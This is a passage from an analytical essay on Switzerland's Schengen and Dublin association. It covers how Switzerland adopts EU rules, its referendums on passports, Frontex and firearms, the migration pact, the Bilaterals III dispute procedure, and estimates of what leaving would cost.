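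The agreements entered into force on 1 March 2008 (European Parliament, *EC/Switzerland agreement*, 2008). Switzerland's share of the administrative costs was 7.286% of €8.1 million, or about €590,000 a year before adjustment for inflation. As with Norway and Iceland, checks on people could end only after a further unanimous Council decision under Article 15, which came in November 2008. They ended at the land borders on 12 December 2008 and at airports on 29 March 2009. Switzerland had waited more than four years since signing, compared with 22 months for Norway and Iceland. Swiss officers may still stop cars to check for undeclared goods such as meat or wine, because Switzerland is outside the EU's customs union.

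The EU notified Switzerland of 49 numbered developments of the Schengen acquis between the agreement's signature and its entry into force. Under Article 14, the 30-day period for replying to all of them began on the day the agreement took effect. The Swiss government decided on dozens of them on 20 February 2008 and sent its replies on 28 March, two days before the deadline.

### Who accepts the measures

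By January 2025 the EU had notified Switzerland of more than 460 developments of the Schengen and Dublin rules, according to *Schengen/Dublin* (2025), a page by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA). Parliament had approved about 12% of them. The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) counted 498 Schengen notifications by 30 April 2026 in its *Liste der notifizierten Weiterentwicklungen des Schengen-Besitzstands* (2026), or about two a month since Switzerland signed the association agreement. They contained 537 valid legal acts, of which 215 were already obsolete. The office's *Liste der notifizierten Weiterentwicklungen des Dublin/Eurodac-Besitzstands* (2026) adds seven acts on asylum.

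Each act takes one of three routes through the Swiss system.

- Noting. The government takes note of an act that creates no new obligations for Switzerland. One example eased visas for athletes and officials at the 2006 Winter Olympics in Turin.
- Government approval. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, accepts the act by exchanging diplomatic notes with the EU. It accepted the Visa Code of 2009, which governs how consulates issue short-stay visas, in this way.
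- Parliamentary approval. The Federal Council accepts the act on condition that parliament agrees, and voters can then request a referendum.

The Bundesamt für Justiz's *Umsetzungsbedarf bei Weiterentwicklungen des Schengen- bzw. Dublin/Eurodac-Besitzstands* (2026) lists 56 parliamentary cases as of March 2026, and the Dublin list contains two more. Together they account for 58 of 544 acts, or just under 11%, about double the share Switzerland predicted in 2004. They have led to only three popular votes, on biometric passports in 2009, firearms in 2019 and the border agency Frontex in 2022. These votes covered five acts, less than 1% of the total, and voters said yes each time.

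So in roughly nine cases out of ten, the Federal Council alone decides whether to consent. This is less worrying because the FDFA describes most developments as technical or limited in scope, and few parliaments debate details such as the specifications of a fingerprint database. Switzerland also decides for itself which route an act takes, and the EU requires only an answer, whether it comes from a minister or the electorate.

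Swiss officials help to prepare EU measures by discussing the drafts in Brussels, and the Federal Council can usually accept the result without approval from anyone outside the administration. The FDFA argues that taking part in these discussions matters a great deal because decisions there are often made without a vote. If so, the Swiss position on most measures is effectively settled before the EU adopts them, when parliament has no formal power of approval. The referendum matters mainly as a threat. Officials know that about one act in nine could go to a referendum, which gives them some reason to raise objections early.

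### How strict the deadlines are in practice

Switzerland has missed deadlines several times without losing the agreement. The clearest case is the 2019 regulation that enlarged Frontex. Switzerland opened a public consultation on it in December 2019, so the two-year deadline had passed by December 2021 at the latest. The popular vote took place on 15 May 2022, and Switzerland confirmed its acceptance ten days later. The delay was formally a ground for termination, but the agreement continued.

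An earlier regulation, from 2011, set up eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases. In 2012 both chambers of the Swiss parliament returned the bill to the government, and they did not hold the final vote until December 2016. Nobody requested a referendum, so on a literal reading the two-year limit did not apply, but Switzerland took more than five years to accept a measure that Norway would have had to settle in six months. The EU may have been patient because the two sides still had to agree on the terms of Swiss participation in the agency, which they did in a supplementary agreement signed in 2018.

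Parliament has also come close to refusing a measure outright. On 17 September 2020 the National Council, the lower house, voted down the bill to adopt new rules for the Schengen Information System, the shared police database. The Council of States, the upper house, passed a version in early December, and the National Council agreed to it four days later. Switzerland had been applying parts of the new rules provisionally since December 2019.

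These cases suggest that the EU doesn't automatically enforce the timetable against a state that is clearly moving towards accepting a measure. They are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a definite refusal, because Switzerland has never definitively refused a measure.

### Biometric passports, 2009

The first Schengen measure put to a Swiss referendum required passports to carry a chip with the holder's facial image and two fingerprints. Voters approved it on 17 May 2009 with 50.1% in favour, a margin of fewer than 6,000 votes out of about 1.9 million.

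Opponents on both the left and the right objected mainly to a central database in which the government would store every passport holder's fingerprints. They feared that the police would eventually search it and that criminals might break into it, and they doubted that the passport chips were secure. Supporters replied that biometric passports were harder to forge and that Switzerland needed them to keep visa-free travel to the United States. They also warned that a refusal could trigger the termination clause and bring back checks at the land borders, which had ended only five months earlier.

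The clause was a weaker argument here than it looked, because the EU regulation required the chip and the fingerprints on it but not the central database, which Switzerland had added. A voter could accept everything the EU required and still vote no to get rid of the database. After a no vote, Parliament would have had to pass a new bill quickly, since Switzerland was due to introduce the passports by 1 March 2010, two years after the agreement took effect. This deadline weakened the no side's case and put pressure on voters to accept the database along with the EU requirements.

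The result also shows that the threat of termination doesn't guarantee a yes vote. If about 3,000 people had voted the other way, the Mixed Committee would have had to decide whether to end the agreement over a database that the EU had not demanded.

### Frontex, 2022

Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, helps states guard the outer border and return people with no right to stay. The 2019 regulation gave it a standing corps that was to reach 10,000 officers. As a result, Switzerland would send more staff, and its annual contribution would rise from 24 million francs in 2021 to an estimated 61 million in 2027.

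A network of refugee and migrant activists launched the referendum, and the Social Democrats and Greens supported it. They accused Frontex of complicity in pushbacks, in which border guards force people back across a border without letting them apply for asylum. The accusation gained weight when Frontex's director, Fabrice Leggeri, resigned about two weeks before the vote, after an investigation by the EU's anti-fraud office. The Social Democrats also wanted parliament to balance the extra money by admitting more refugees directly from crisis regions.

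The government replied that Switzerland could do more about abuses from inside the agency, where it has a seat on the management board with limited voting rights, than by withholding money. It relied more on the termination clause, warning that a no vote would start the 90-day period and that Switzerland could be out of both Schengen and Dublin within about six months. Opponents called this scaremongering. They expected parliament to pass an improved bill within the 90 days, and they doubted that the EU would want a non-member in the middle of its border-free area.

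The measure passed with 71.5% in favour and a majority in every canton. People who approved of Frontex and people who only wanted to stay in Schengen both had to vote yes, so we can't tell from the result how many there were of each. The government's warning was correct on the strict wording of the treaty. But the opponents had a point about how likely it was to come true, because the two-year limit for this measure had expired months earlier and the EU had not acted on it.

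Switzerland could also have met most of the opponents' demands at home. A no vote would not have changed how Frontex behaved in the Aegean, because the regulation was already in force and the agency would have continued without Swiss money. The Swiss parliament, however, could decide on refugee admissions. In both 2009 and 2022, a Swiss vote could realistically change only the domestic part of the package.

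### The migration pact: bound by some parts and not others

The EU adopted its Pact on Migration and Asylum, a set of ten laws, in May 2024. Switzerland has to apply only what builds on Schengen or Dublin. According to the FDFA, that means five of the laws, some only in part.

| Part of the pact | Position of Switzerland |
|---|---|
| Identity, health and security checks on people who enter irregularly | Bound, at its international airports |
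| Enlarged Eurodac database of asylum seekers' fingerprints and photographs | Bound |
| Rules on which state handles an asylum application | Bound |
| Faster asylum procedures at the border for people with little prospect of protection | Not bound |
| Solidarity mechanism to help states that receive many migrants | Not bound, but may take part voluntarily |

Switzerland can be required to apply only part of an EU law. Regulation 2024/1351 contains both the rules on which state is responsible for an asylum applicant and the solidarity mechanism, but only the responsibility rules bind Switzerland. This suits Switzerland rather well, because those rules let it return asylum seekers to Italy or Greece, while the obligation to relieve those countries in exchange falls on EU members. EU governments accepted the two parts as a bargain, so they could fairly complain that Switzerland gets the benefit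 without the obligation. Switzerland's voluntary participation in the solidarity mechanism partly answers this complaint, although it can stop whenever it likes.

The partial duty follows from how the EU defined the association. Switzerland agreed to apply only acts that develop the listed Schengen and Dublin rules, not everything the EU calls migration policy. A state's protection against new obligations therefore depends largely on how the subject matter is defined, because it does not need a right of refusal for measures outside that definition.

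Switzerland took 20 months to adopt the binding parts. The EU notified them on 17 May 2024, and the Federal Council accepted them on 14 August, subject to parliament's approval. That was about three months after the EU had adopted them, although the rule is 30 days. Parliament approved them on 26 September 2025, and the period for requesting a referendum expired unused on 15 January 2026. Switzerland confirmed its acceptance on 26 January, less than four months before the two-year limit of 17 May 2026. The date of that limit comes from a government report published on Demokratis, a Swiss website for public consultations.

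Even this fairly fast timetable left little time for a vote. If opponents had submitted their signatures in January, the first practicable federal voting day would have been 14 June, four weeks after the limit. An ordinary Swiss legislative process takes nearly all of the two years allowed, even though that is much longer than Norway's six months.

Putting the rules into practice took longer. The exchanges of notes on the entry checks and on the Eurodac fingerprint database took effect on 26 January 2026. In February the justice ministry began consulting on a new ordinance for the database (EJPD's *Neue nationale Eurodac-Verordnung aufgrund der Übernahme und Umsetzung des EU-Migrations- und Asylpakts* (2026)). At the end of April the Federal Office of Justice still had no date for the regulations on responsibility for asylum applications and on migration crises.

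### The single-market package: countermeasures in place of termination

Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating another set of agreements, often called Bilaterals III, in December 2024. The package concerns the single market and does not change the Schengen agreement or its termination clause. Like the Schengen agreement, it is meant to keep a non-member's rules in line with the EU's, but it sets different consequences for refusing to adopt a rule.

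Most of Switzerland's existing market agreements cover only the EU rules in force when the parties signed or last updated them, and an update needs both sides' consent. Under the package, Switzerland would adopt new EU rules as they are introduced in fields such as air and land transport, product approval and the free movement of persons. This would apply within the scope of each agreement, with some negotiated exceptions. Switzerland would have a right to take part in preparing the rules and would still decide on each act under its own procedures, including a referendum where the constitution allows one.

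If Switzerland refused a rule, the next steps would be as follows.

1. The two sides look for a solution in the joint committee that manages the agreement.
2. If they find none, either side can take the dispute to an arbitration tribunal to which each appoints the same number of members.
3. If the case turns on the meaning of EU law, the tribunal asks the EU's Court of Justice for an interpretation, which binds it. The tribunal itself then decides who has broken the agreement.
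4. If Switzerland loses and still does not comply, the EU may take countermeasures in the agreement concerned or in another single-market agreement. They must be proportionate, and Switzerland can ask the tribunal to review whether they are.

If Switzerland refused a rule on lift safety, Swiss lift makers might lose their easy access to the EU market, but aircraft and lorries would cross the border as before. Under the Schengen clause, refusing a rule of similar importance would put the whole association at risk.

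The weaker party might not be better off with the milder penalty. Ending Schengen association would hurt the EU as well, so Switzerland can hope that the Mixed Committee would find a way out, and its experience with deadlines gives some support to that hope. A small, lawful countermeasure would do the EU little harm, so the EU would probably be readier to use one. Switzerland would gain a realistic option of refusing a rule and accepting a countermeasure, but it would have to expect the EU to impose one.

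Supporters answer that the EU already penalises Switzerland for disagreements, with no tribunal to limit the penalties. In May 2021, after the Swiss government abandoned talks on an earlier framework agreement, the EU declined to update the mutual recognition of medical devices, and Swiss manufacturers lost their simplified access to the EU market. The new rules would at least require the size of a penalty to reflect the offence. *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (Le News, 2026) reports that Christophe Grudler, a French centrist in the European Parliament, also argued that the agreements would make everyday life easier, particularly for cross-border workers.

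Opponents object mainly to the continuous adoption of EU rules and to the role of the EU's court. *59. Sessionsrückblick von Nationalrat Thomas Aeschi* (Aeschi 2026), a slide deck by a Swiss People's Party member of the National Council, calls the package an "EU-Unterwerfungsvertrag", or treaty of submission to the EU. That is an overstatement, because Switzerland may reject the treaty and, under it, may refuse individual rules. A more serious objection is that the arbitration tribunal must follow the EU court's interpretation of EU law, so it is not neutral on the point that decides many disputes. Voters who reject a rule in a referendum also do so knowing that a penalty may follow. The same complaint applies to Schengen, though the penalty under the package is smaller.

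The EU side had critics too. Le News reported that the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group opposed both continuous adoption and the dispute procedure, and that The Left abstained out of concern that Switzerland would be drawn into the EU's geostrategic orbit.

The Swiss government signed the package on 2 March 2026. In September the Council of States backed it in principle by 29 votes to 15 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026). On 1 October, after some 22 hours of debate, it approved the part that updates existing agreements (Bulleri, *Ständerat heisst alle Bundesbeschlüsse im Stabilisierungspaket gut*, 2026). The senators also toughened the rules on referendums and immigration (Le News, *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal*, 2026) and postponed the electricity agreement. The European Parliament gave its consent on 25 November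 by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions.

The National Council set aside six days for the package in its session from 30 November to 18 December. One of the harder questions was what kind of referendum to hold, and two of the council's committees disagreed on it in November, Le News reported. The committee on political institutions voted 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum, which requires a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters. The foreign affairs committee voted 15 to 10 for an optional one, which requires only a simple majority of voters. The minority on the foreign affairs committee argued that the agreements would have far-reaching consequences for Switzerland's institutions. The choice could decide the outcome, because small rural cantons count as much as Zurich in a mandatory vote and tend to be more sceptical of the EU. Schengen association, which carries a harsher penalty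 for refusal, needed only a simple majority of voters, which it won in 2005.

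## Influence without a vote: the 2017 firearms directive

The EU's 2017 firearms directive is the best-known counterexample to the common criticism that associated states adopt Schengen rules without shaping them. The directive, an EU law that each state must write into its own legislation, includes an exception for former soldiers that only Switzerland qualifies to use. Three EU governments voted against the directive but were outvoted, and one of them then challenged the Swiss exception in court and lost.

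### The proposal and the Swiss army rifle

Gun law became part of Schengen because a person who buys a rifle in one state can drive it into the next without a border check. The EU has had common minimum rules since 1991. Category A covers weapons that private individuals may not normally own, and category B covers weapons that need a permit.

The 2017 revision followed the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris and Copenhagen. Kirst notes in *Firearms Regulation in the European Union* that the attackers used illegally reactivated or illegally acquired guns. The Commission published its proposal on 18 November 2015, five days after gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris. It had not assessed the proposal's likely effects and relied instead on an evaluation of the old rules (Kirst 2019). An associated state's experts get their first chance to comment while the Commission is drafting, so a rushed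 proposal probably gives them less time to spot problems.

Switzerland had a problem with this proposal because it would have restricted the semi-automatic rifles that soldiers may keep when they leave the army. Military service is compulsory for Swiss men, and just over 10% of conscripts keep their rifles, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss gain special clause in gun agreement* (2016). The army first converts these rifles from automatic fire to semi-automatic, which means one shot for each pull of the trigger.

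In March 2016 the Swiss justice minister, Simonetta Sommaruga, assured the public that the custom was safe. A revised draft could still have caused trouble, and the Swiss representative reportedly lobbied hard for a change. Sommaruga took part in a meeting of EU interior and justice ministers in Luxembourg on 10 June 2016, where the ministers agreed on a text with a special clause.

The final version of the clause applies to states with general conscription that have transferred military firearms to departing soldiers "over the last 50 years" (quoted in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union*, 2019). Such a state may let a former soldier keep one service rifle, but it must convert the rifle to semi-automatic fire and check periodically that the owner is not a danger.

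Legally, Switzerland gained less than this suggests. Under the clause, a former soldier counts as a target shooter and must meet the directive's ordinary conditions, including regular practice and membership of a shooting club. Any EU state may authorise target shooters to own converted rifles on those conditions, so a Swiss veteran who was active in a club could arguably have kept his rifle without the special clause. Still, the clause described the Swiss custom in EU law, though not by name, and the Swiss government could point to it at home.

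Some EU members also had objections. NRA-ILA (2016), the lobbying arm of the US National Rifle Association, reported that Finland was worried about its defence, and that Germany, Italy, Poland and the Czech Republic resisted the strictest provisions. A gun lobby has reason to play up such resistance, but Poland and the Czech Republic later voted against the directive. The text also gained exceptions that other states could use. The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2017/853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) allows states to authorise prohibited weapons for national defence, including voluntary military training, which is close to Finland's concern.

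Swiss lobbying therefore can't have been the only reason the proposal was loosened. But only Switzerland meets the 50-year condition, so that condition is hard to explain except as a concession to the Swiss.

### Three governments outvoted

The European Parliament approved the directive on 14 March 2017. The Council adopted it on 25 April, with Poland, the Czech Republic and Luxembourg voting against, as Agence Europe's *Ministers definitively adopt Firearms Directive* (2017) reported.

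The opponents wanted different things. In statements attached to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), Luxembourg complained that the exemptions for target shooters were so broad that they weakened the ban on the most dangerous weapons. The Czech government called the ban unclear and unnecessary, and parts of the directive disproportionate and discriminatory.

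A Swiss vote would not have changed the result. Opponents could have blocked the directive with either 13 of the 28 governments or at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three governments that voted no represented about 49 million people out of 511 million, or just under 10%. If Switzerland had been a member and voted with them, its 8.4 million people would have raised the share to about 11%.

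Switzerland did not necessarily have more influence than the Czech Republic. The Czech government wanted to remove a central part of the law, while Switzerland wanted an exception for a group of its own citizens, which required almost no concession from the other governments. Switzerland also failed to stop the rest of the directive, which restricts semi-automatic long guns with magazines of more than 10 rounds. The standard Swiss army rifle has a 20-round magazine, so a Swiss civilian who bought one second-hand would face the new restrictions.

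### The Czech lawsuit

The Czech Republic asked the Court of Justice in August 2017 to annul the directive, and Hungary and Poland supported the challenge. Kirst points out that governments outvoted in the Council have often gone to court afterwards. An EU member can challenge any EU law without showing that the law specially affects it. Switzerland does not have this right, so if it had lost in the negotiations, it would have had much less chance of getting the court to hear its objections.

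Three of the four Czech arguments concerned the EU's power to pass the directive, its proportionality and its legal clarity. In the fourth, the Czech government said that the clause was "tailor-made" for the Swiss and therefore discriminated against everyone else, including the other associated states. It argued that a long tradition of handing out army rifles does not make anyone safer, and that 50 years was an arbitrary number.

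The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the whole action on 3 December 2019. It accepted that only Switzerland met the conditions, but held that this was not enough to prove discrimination. EU law requires equal treatment of comparable situations, so the Czech government also had to show that some other state was in a position comparable to Switzerland's.

The judges decided that none was. They followed their adviser in the case, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who had reasoned that Switzerland's tradition gave it proven experience in tracing the weapons and monitoring their owners, so it was reasonable to assume that the exception would not endanger the public. A state without such a system lacked that experience. The Czech government had not named any state with a younger system that the 50-year condition excluded.

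Hungary also objected that the clause could actually be harsher on former soldiers, because they had to undergo periodic checks in addition to meeting the ordinary conditions for target shooters. The Court replied that the clause was a separate exception and could have separate conditions.

The Court's reasoning is a little circular. If only a state with a long tradition can be compared with Switzerland, a clause that favours a long tradition can hardly ever be discriminatory. The argument about experience is better, because it connects the tradition with public safety, but the judges assumed the connection rather than examining Swiss records. They generally give EU lawmakers wide discretion over such political choices. The ruling therefore allows the EU to make an exception for a non-member when the EU has a plausible reason, but it does not entitle a non-member to an exception.

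### The Swiss referendum of May 2019

Switzerland still had to adopt the directive. Parliament passed the necessary changes to the weapons law in September 2018, and a coalition of shooting associations collected about 125,000 signatures against them, well over the 50,000 it needed. The Swiss People's Party was the only large party to support the opponents.

The new law reclassified semi-automatic weapons with large magazines as prohibited, but people could still get them with an exceptional permit. A sport shooter with such a permit would have to show after five years, and again after ten, that he belonged to a club or shot regularly. Soldiers leaving the army could keep their rifles as before. Opponents said the law would burden honest shooters while doing nothing about terrorists, who don't apply for permits. They also saw it as the first step towards disarming the Swiss, since the EU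 could tighten the directive again and Switzerland would have to follow.

The government replied that the changes were modest and that a no vote would put Schengen and Dublin membership at risk. The deadline for accepting the directive was the end of May, less than two weeks after the referendum. Opponents thought the EU would never end the association over a gun law. On 19 May 2019 the law passed with 63.7% in favour, and Ticino was the only canton to reject it.

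The threat to Schengen probably persuaded many voters, since it was the government's main argument and many of them had no gun and little interest in magazine sizes. But the special clause also helped, because it deprived opponents of their best argument. In 2011, 56.3% of Swiss voters had rejected a proposal to make soldiers store their weapons in arsenals instead of at home, so a campaign against a law that took away veterans' rifles could well have succeeded.

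In 2016, EU governments had reason to consider what would happen if Swiss voters rejected the directive. The termination clause would start to run, and the EU would have to either make a concession after all or lose Switzerland from the Schengen area. Granting a small exception in advance was better for the EU than either outcome. No source shows that ministers reasoned this way, but it would explain why a state without a vote got its own clause in the directive. It also suggests that the termination clause can give an associated state some leverage, provided that its voters might actually reject a measure and that the EU would want to avoid losing the state.

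### When associated states are heard

The 2017 firearms directive shows that associated states can shape the rules, but one case is little evidence of how often they do. People remember a successful exception, while a suggestion that a working group ignored doesn't appear in the law. Research on the Mixed Committee gives a better idea of what usually happens.

Wichmann (2006), in *The Participation of the Schengen Associates*, studied the committee partly through interviews with officials. A source at Norway's mission in Brussels was confident that expertise mattered more than nationality among experts. The legal scholar Astrid Epiney, whom Wichmann cites, was more sceptical, pointing out that associated states may speak but that nothing in the procedure ensures they have real influence.

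Both can be right. When a working group is deciding how a database should handle misspelt names, most members have no strong preference and will listen to whoever understands the problem. But if governments have already taken political positions, they can more easily ignore a good argument from a state that can't vote.

Associated states also need staff to make themselves heard. Wichmann counted about 12 expert groups that dealt only with Schengen matters, and others that did so occasionally. A state has to read the drafts, prepare a position and send someone who can defend it, which is a heavy workload for Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people. Associated states can share the work and speak together, but their aims may differ. When Switzerland was about to join, officials expected the Norwegians to want more cooperation and the Swiss to want less.

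More recent evidence also suggests that preparation matters. Kühn and Trondal's *Access, capacity and influence* (2023), a large survey of officials, found that those from associated states such as Norway may influence EU policy in their own fields, and that the way a country organises its administration affects how much. Because the officials were reporting on themselves, this is weaker evidence than a change to EU legislation. Georges Baur, a former senior official of the European Free Trade Association, described one such change in NZZ's *EU gibt Schweiz Mitspracherecht* (2025). Liechtenstein persuaded the EU to delete from a money-laundering directive a provision that would have brought in later rules without consulting the EEA states. This concerned the EEA rather than Schengen, but the method was the same, and Baur advised the Swiss to prepare well and expand their presence in Brussels.

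The associated states have done worst when the EU moved a subject out of the Mixed Committee. Wichmann describes two such cases. One concerned the European Arrest Warrant, under which one state's courts hand a suspect over to another state with few checks. The Commission's proposal treated the warrant as part of Schengen, which would have given Norway and Iceland a place in the talks. The Council's lawyers disagreed, arguing that a measure belongs to Schengen only if open borders strictly require it, so the two states had no place. They eventually got a similar arrangement through a separate treaty, which took effect in 2019.

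The other case was Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Its residents would need a way to cross EU territory once those two countries joined, and the Council moved the question from its visa group to a foreign policy body in which the associated states had no seat. In both cases the associated states wanted to take part, but their right to speak did not help them because the discussion was held elsewhere, and they had no vote on where to hold it.

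### Decisions taken without a vote

Wichmann's interviews partly support the FDFA's argument that being consulted matters because decisions are often made without a vote. The associated states were fairly satisfied with the Mixed Committee, and interviewees said serious disagreements were rare partly because the Council usually seeks consensus. When there is no vote, a Swiss official proposing a sensible amendment is in much the same position as an official from a member state.

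But everyone in the room knows who could vote if consensus failed. A chair seeking consensus has to work out which unhappy governments could form a blocking minority, and will take most care to satisfy those, but Switzerland can't be part of one. The Council did vote on the firearms directive, and the majority adopted it over the objections of three members. It could have done so over Swiss objections at least as easily.

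Wichmann's study is also old. She finished it in 2005, before Switzerland had joined Schengen and before the European Parliament became an equal lawmaker. Much of the final bargaining now takes place between the Parliament and the Council, without the associates. The Swiss clause survived this stage in late 2016, but EU ministers had already adopted it in their own position. An associated state that has not convinced the member governments before they adopt their position will find it hard to change the text afterwards.

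So the FDFA is right about uncontroversial technical measures, which make up most of the acts Switzerland adopts. To influence contested laws, an associated state needs allies with votes, or a request so small that nobody opposes it.

The EU is unlikely to close this gap by giving the associates a vote on legislation. In *Friend Zone Forever*, Öberg attributes the exclusion of non-members to the EU's "decision-making autonomy", a legal principle that reserves formal influence over EU decisions to the member states. She considers the principle's purpose compelling because the members form a political community based on trust and must protect its integrity.

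### Votes on the boards of Frontex and eu-LISA

The associated states have some votes in the EU's agencies, which carry out laws rather than make them, but they generally have no vote there. According to Lavenex (2022), in *Third-country participation in EU agencies*, the EEA agreement allows Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to sit on agency boards with all the rights of a member except the vote. She adds that these boards seldom vote, so the states lose less than one might think.

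Two Schengen agencies go further. Under separate agreements, the first of them made with Norway and Iceland in 2007, each associated state has a representative on the management board of Frontex who may vote on a limited list of questions:

- operations at the state's own external border, which also require its consent
- operations elsewhere that use its staff or equipment
- risk analyses that directly affect it
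- training, except for the common curriculum

The first of these is a real veto. Frontex can't run an operation at Norway's border with Russia if Norway's representative votes no, even if every EU member is in favour.

At eu-LISA, which runs the shared databases, the four states vote on technical matters concerning the systems they use, including tests and specifications, training, and reports on how well the systems work. They have no vote on the budget or the choice of director at either agency. Switzerland can therefore vote on how Frontex uses Swiss officers but not on the budget that its annual contribution helps to fund. The 2019 enlargement of Frontex was a matter of EU legislation, so no board could have prevented it.

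## What leaving costs: Switzerland, Britain and Denmark

No state has ever left the Schengen area, so estimates of the consequences rely on a forecast published by the Swiss government and on the experience of Britain and Denmark, which have each lost their place in a shared police system. A state that leaves loses benefits, pays for whatever it builds to replace them, and may still face obligations or pressure afterwards.

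### The Swiss forecast of 2018

In February 2018, the Swiss government published a report on what Schengen was worth to the economy, in response to a question from the Social Democrats in parliament. The Swiss Federal Council's *The economic and financial effects of the Schengen/Dublin association* (2018) summarises it in English. The report's economic figures come from a study the government commissioned from Ecoplan, a Swiss consultancy. *Volkswirtschaftliche Auswirkungen eines Wegfalls der Schengen-Assoziierung der Schweiz* (2017) compared Switzerland in 2030 inside and outside Schengen and Dublin. In both scenarios, Switzerland kept its other treaties with the EU, including the free movement of persons.

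Ecoplan first estimated the direct effects of leaving.

- Borders. France, Germany, Italy and Austria would have to check everyone at what had become an outer Schengen border. More than 1.7 million people cross it every day. Long queues would deter many of the 361,000 commuters whom Ecoplan expected to live abroad and work in Switzerland.
- Visas. A Chinese tourist on a trip round Europe would need a separate Swiss visa. Ecoplan expected 15% to 40% of such visitors to skip Switzerland, at a cost of 200 to 530 million francs a year.
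- Asylum. Switzerland could no longer send applicants back to the country responsible for them, and people whom another country had refused could try again in Switzerland. Ecoplan allowed for 1,450 to 14,500 extra applications a year and put the total asylum cost at 353 million to 1.33 billion francs.
- Administration. Switzerland would save about 70 million francs a year in staff and contributions.

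It then fed these effects into a model of several economies in which wages, prices and investment adjust to one another. Border checks had by far the largest effect. With fewer commuters, Swiss firms would earn less on their capital and move some of it abroad. In the main estimates, scarcer labour would raise Swiss wages slightly, so the loss would fall mainly on owners of capital.

| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
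|---|---|---|---|
| Border capacity that neighbours provide | Maximum | Medium | Minimum |
| Commuters who still come | 361,000 | 265,000 | 139,000 |
| Annual loss of income, in francs | 0.05 billion | 4.7 billion | 10.7 billion |
| Loss as a share of national income | 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Fall in GDP | 0.03% | 1.6% | 3.7% |

GDP falls by more than income partly because it includes the wages of foreign commuters, which Ecoplan's income figure leaves out.

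### How far to trust the figures

The government's official range for the income loss, 4.7 to 10.7 billion francs, leaves out the low estimate, in which leaving costs almost nothing. The Swiss Federal Council argued that EU border law and the terrorist threat would give the neighbours little room to be lenient with Switzerland. That is plausible, since keeping queues short would require them to supply more than four times the staff of the Swiss Border Guard and spend about 900 million francs a year. But the same summary takes the bottom of its range for queueing time, 204,000 hours per working day, from the low estimate. If the government considered that estimate realistic enough to use for queueing time, it should also have reported the estimate's income loss.

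Ecoplan was more careful, saying it could not assign probabilities to the three estimates because the result depended on what Switzerland's neighbours did. Neither document modelled the possibility that the EU might agree to lighter checks on the Swiss border.

The middle estimate also depends on assumptions unrelated to borders. Ecoplan assumed that firms in trade-intensive industries become more efficient as they grow. Without that assumption, the fall in GDP shrinks from 1.64% to 0.61%. The fall is 1.06% if Swiss and foreign workers can replace each other more easily than Ecoplan assumed, and 2.57% if they can do so less easily. Ecoplan also expected about a third of the deterred commuters to move to Switzerland, but admitted that it had no empirical basis for that figure.

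Other omissions make the estimates too low. Ecoplan left out business travellers who need visas, traffic backing up into Basel and Geneva, the disruption of the first years, and the loss of police data. The government estimated separately that extra police, cameras and intelligence work to make up for part of the lost data could easily cost 400 to 500 million francs a year.

The effect on public budgets is easier to measure. Between 2012 and 2016, Schengen cost Switzerland about 53 million francs a year, while Dublin saved it about 270 million because Switzerland sent away many more asylum seekers than it took back, leaving a net saving of about 220 million. These numbers are now old, as Swiss payments to Frontex have since risen sharply and Italy stopped taking back almost all Dublin cases in December 2022.

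Politicians have used the forecast selectively. In the parliamentary debate on the firearms directive, justice minister Sommaruga warned of a loss of "up to 11 billion" francs a year, according to the business federation economiesuisse's *Schengen-Abkommen darf nicht riskiert werden*. That was roughly the high estimate, which was about 200 times the low one. *Les conséquences économiques et financières de l'association de la Suisse à Schengen* (Zumofen, 2019) reports that when the National Council discussed the report in 2019, every party except the Swiss People's Party welcomed its findings. The People's Party called the figures greatly exaggerated.

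Nobody seems to have replaced these estimates. An undated fact sheet by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs still gives the fall in GDP as 1.6% to 3.7%. A critical fact sheet from Europa-Magazin lists newer studies from 2025 and 2026, but these concern Switzerland's market treaties with the EU rather than Schengen alone.

The forecast is therefore better evidence of who would determine the cost of leaving than of how large it would be. If Switzerland left Schengen because it disliked following other countries' rules, the cost would still depend on how many border guards France and Italy chose to hire.

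### The June 2026 vote on capping the population

On 14 June 2026 the Swiss voted on a People's Party initiative that could eventually have tested this. It would have required the permanent resident population to stay below 10 million until 2050. About 9.1 million people lived in the country at the end of 2025.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Popular initiative* sets out two population thresholds. Above 9.5 million, the government and parliament would have had to act, particularly on asylum and family reunification, and seek exemptions from treaties that add to population growth. Above 10 million, they would have had to terminate those treaties, including, after two years, the free movement agreement with the EU. The population has grown by about 1.7 million since 2002. At that pace, it would pass 9.5 million around 2031 and 10 million around 2038.

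The consequences for Schengen were less certain. Ending free movement would have voided the other market treaties in the same package because a clause ties them together, but no such clause links them to the Schengen agreement. The government therefore said only that the initiative would call Swiss participation in Schengen and Dublin into question and jeopardise cooperation on security and asylum. After losing free movement with Switzerland, the EU might well have been less willing to keep an open border with it, but it would have had to decide that separately.

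Most of the argument about costs concerned the economy as a whole. Reuters' *Swiss reject population cap in referendum, avoiding EU clash* (2026) reported that businesses feared losing workers from the EU, and commentators compared the vote to the Brexit referendum. Supporters of the cap stressed that without it, public services would stay crowded and rents would keep rising. Their side had dismissed the government's Schengen figures in 2019, so a warning based on those figures was unlikely to change many minds.

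The initiative failed, with 54.8% of voters against it and no majority of the cantons in favour, according to *Analysis of the Swiss vote against capping the population at 10 million* (Lavanchy, 2026). Turnout was 58.9%, about ten points above the recent average. The proposal still appealed to many voters, as Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from Switzerland's population cap vote* (2026) observed. About 45% of voters were willing to put the country's main treaties with the EU at risk, though many of them may have doubted that the EU would let it come to that.

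### Britain and the Schengen Information System

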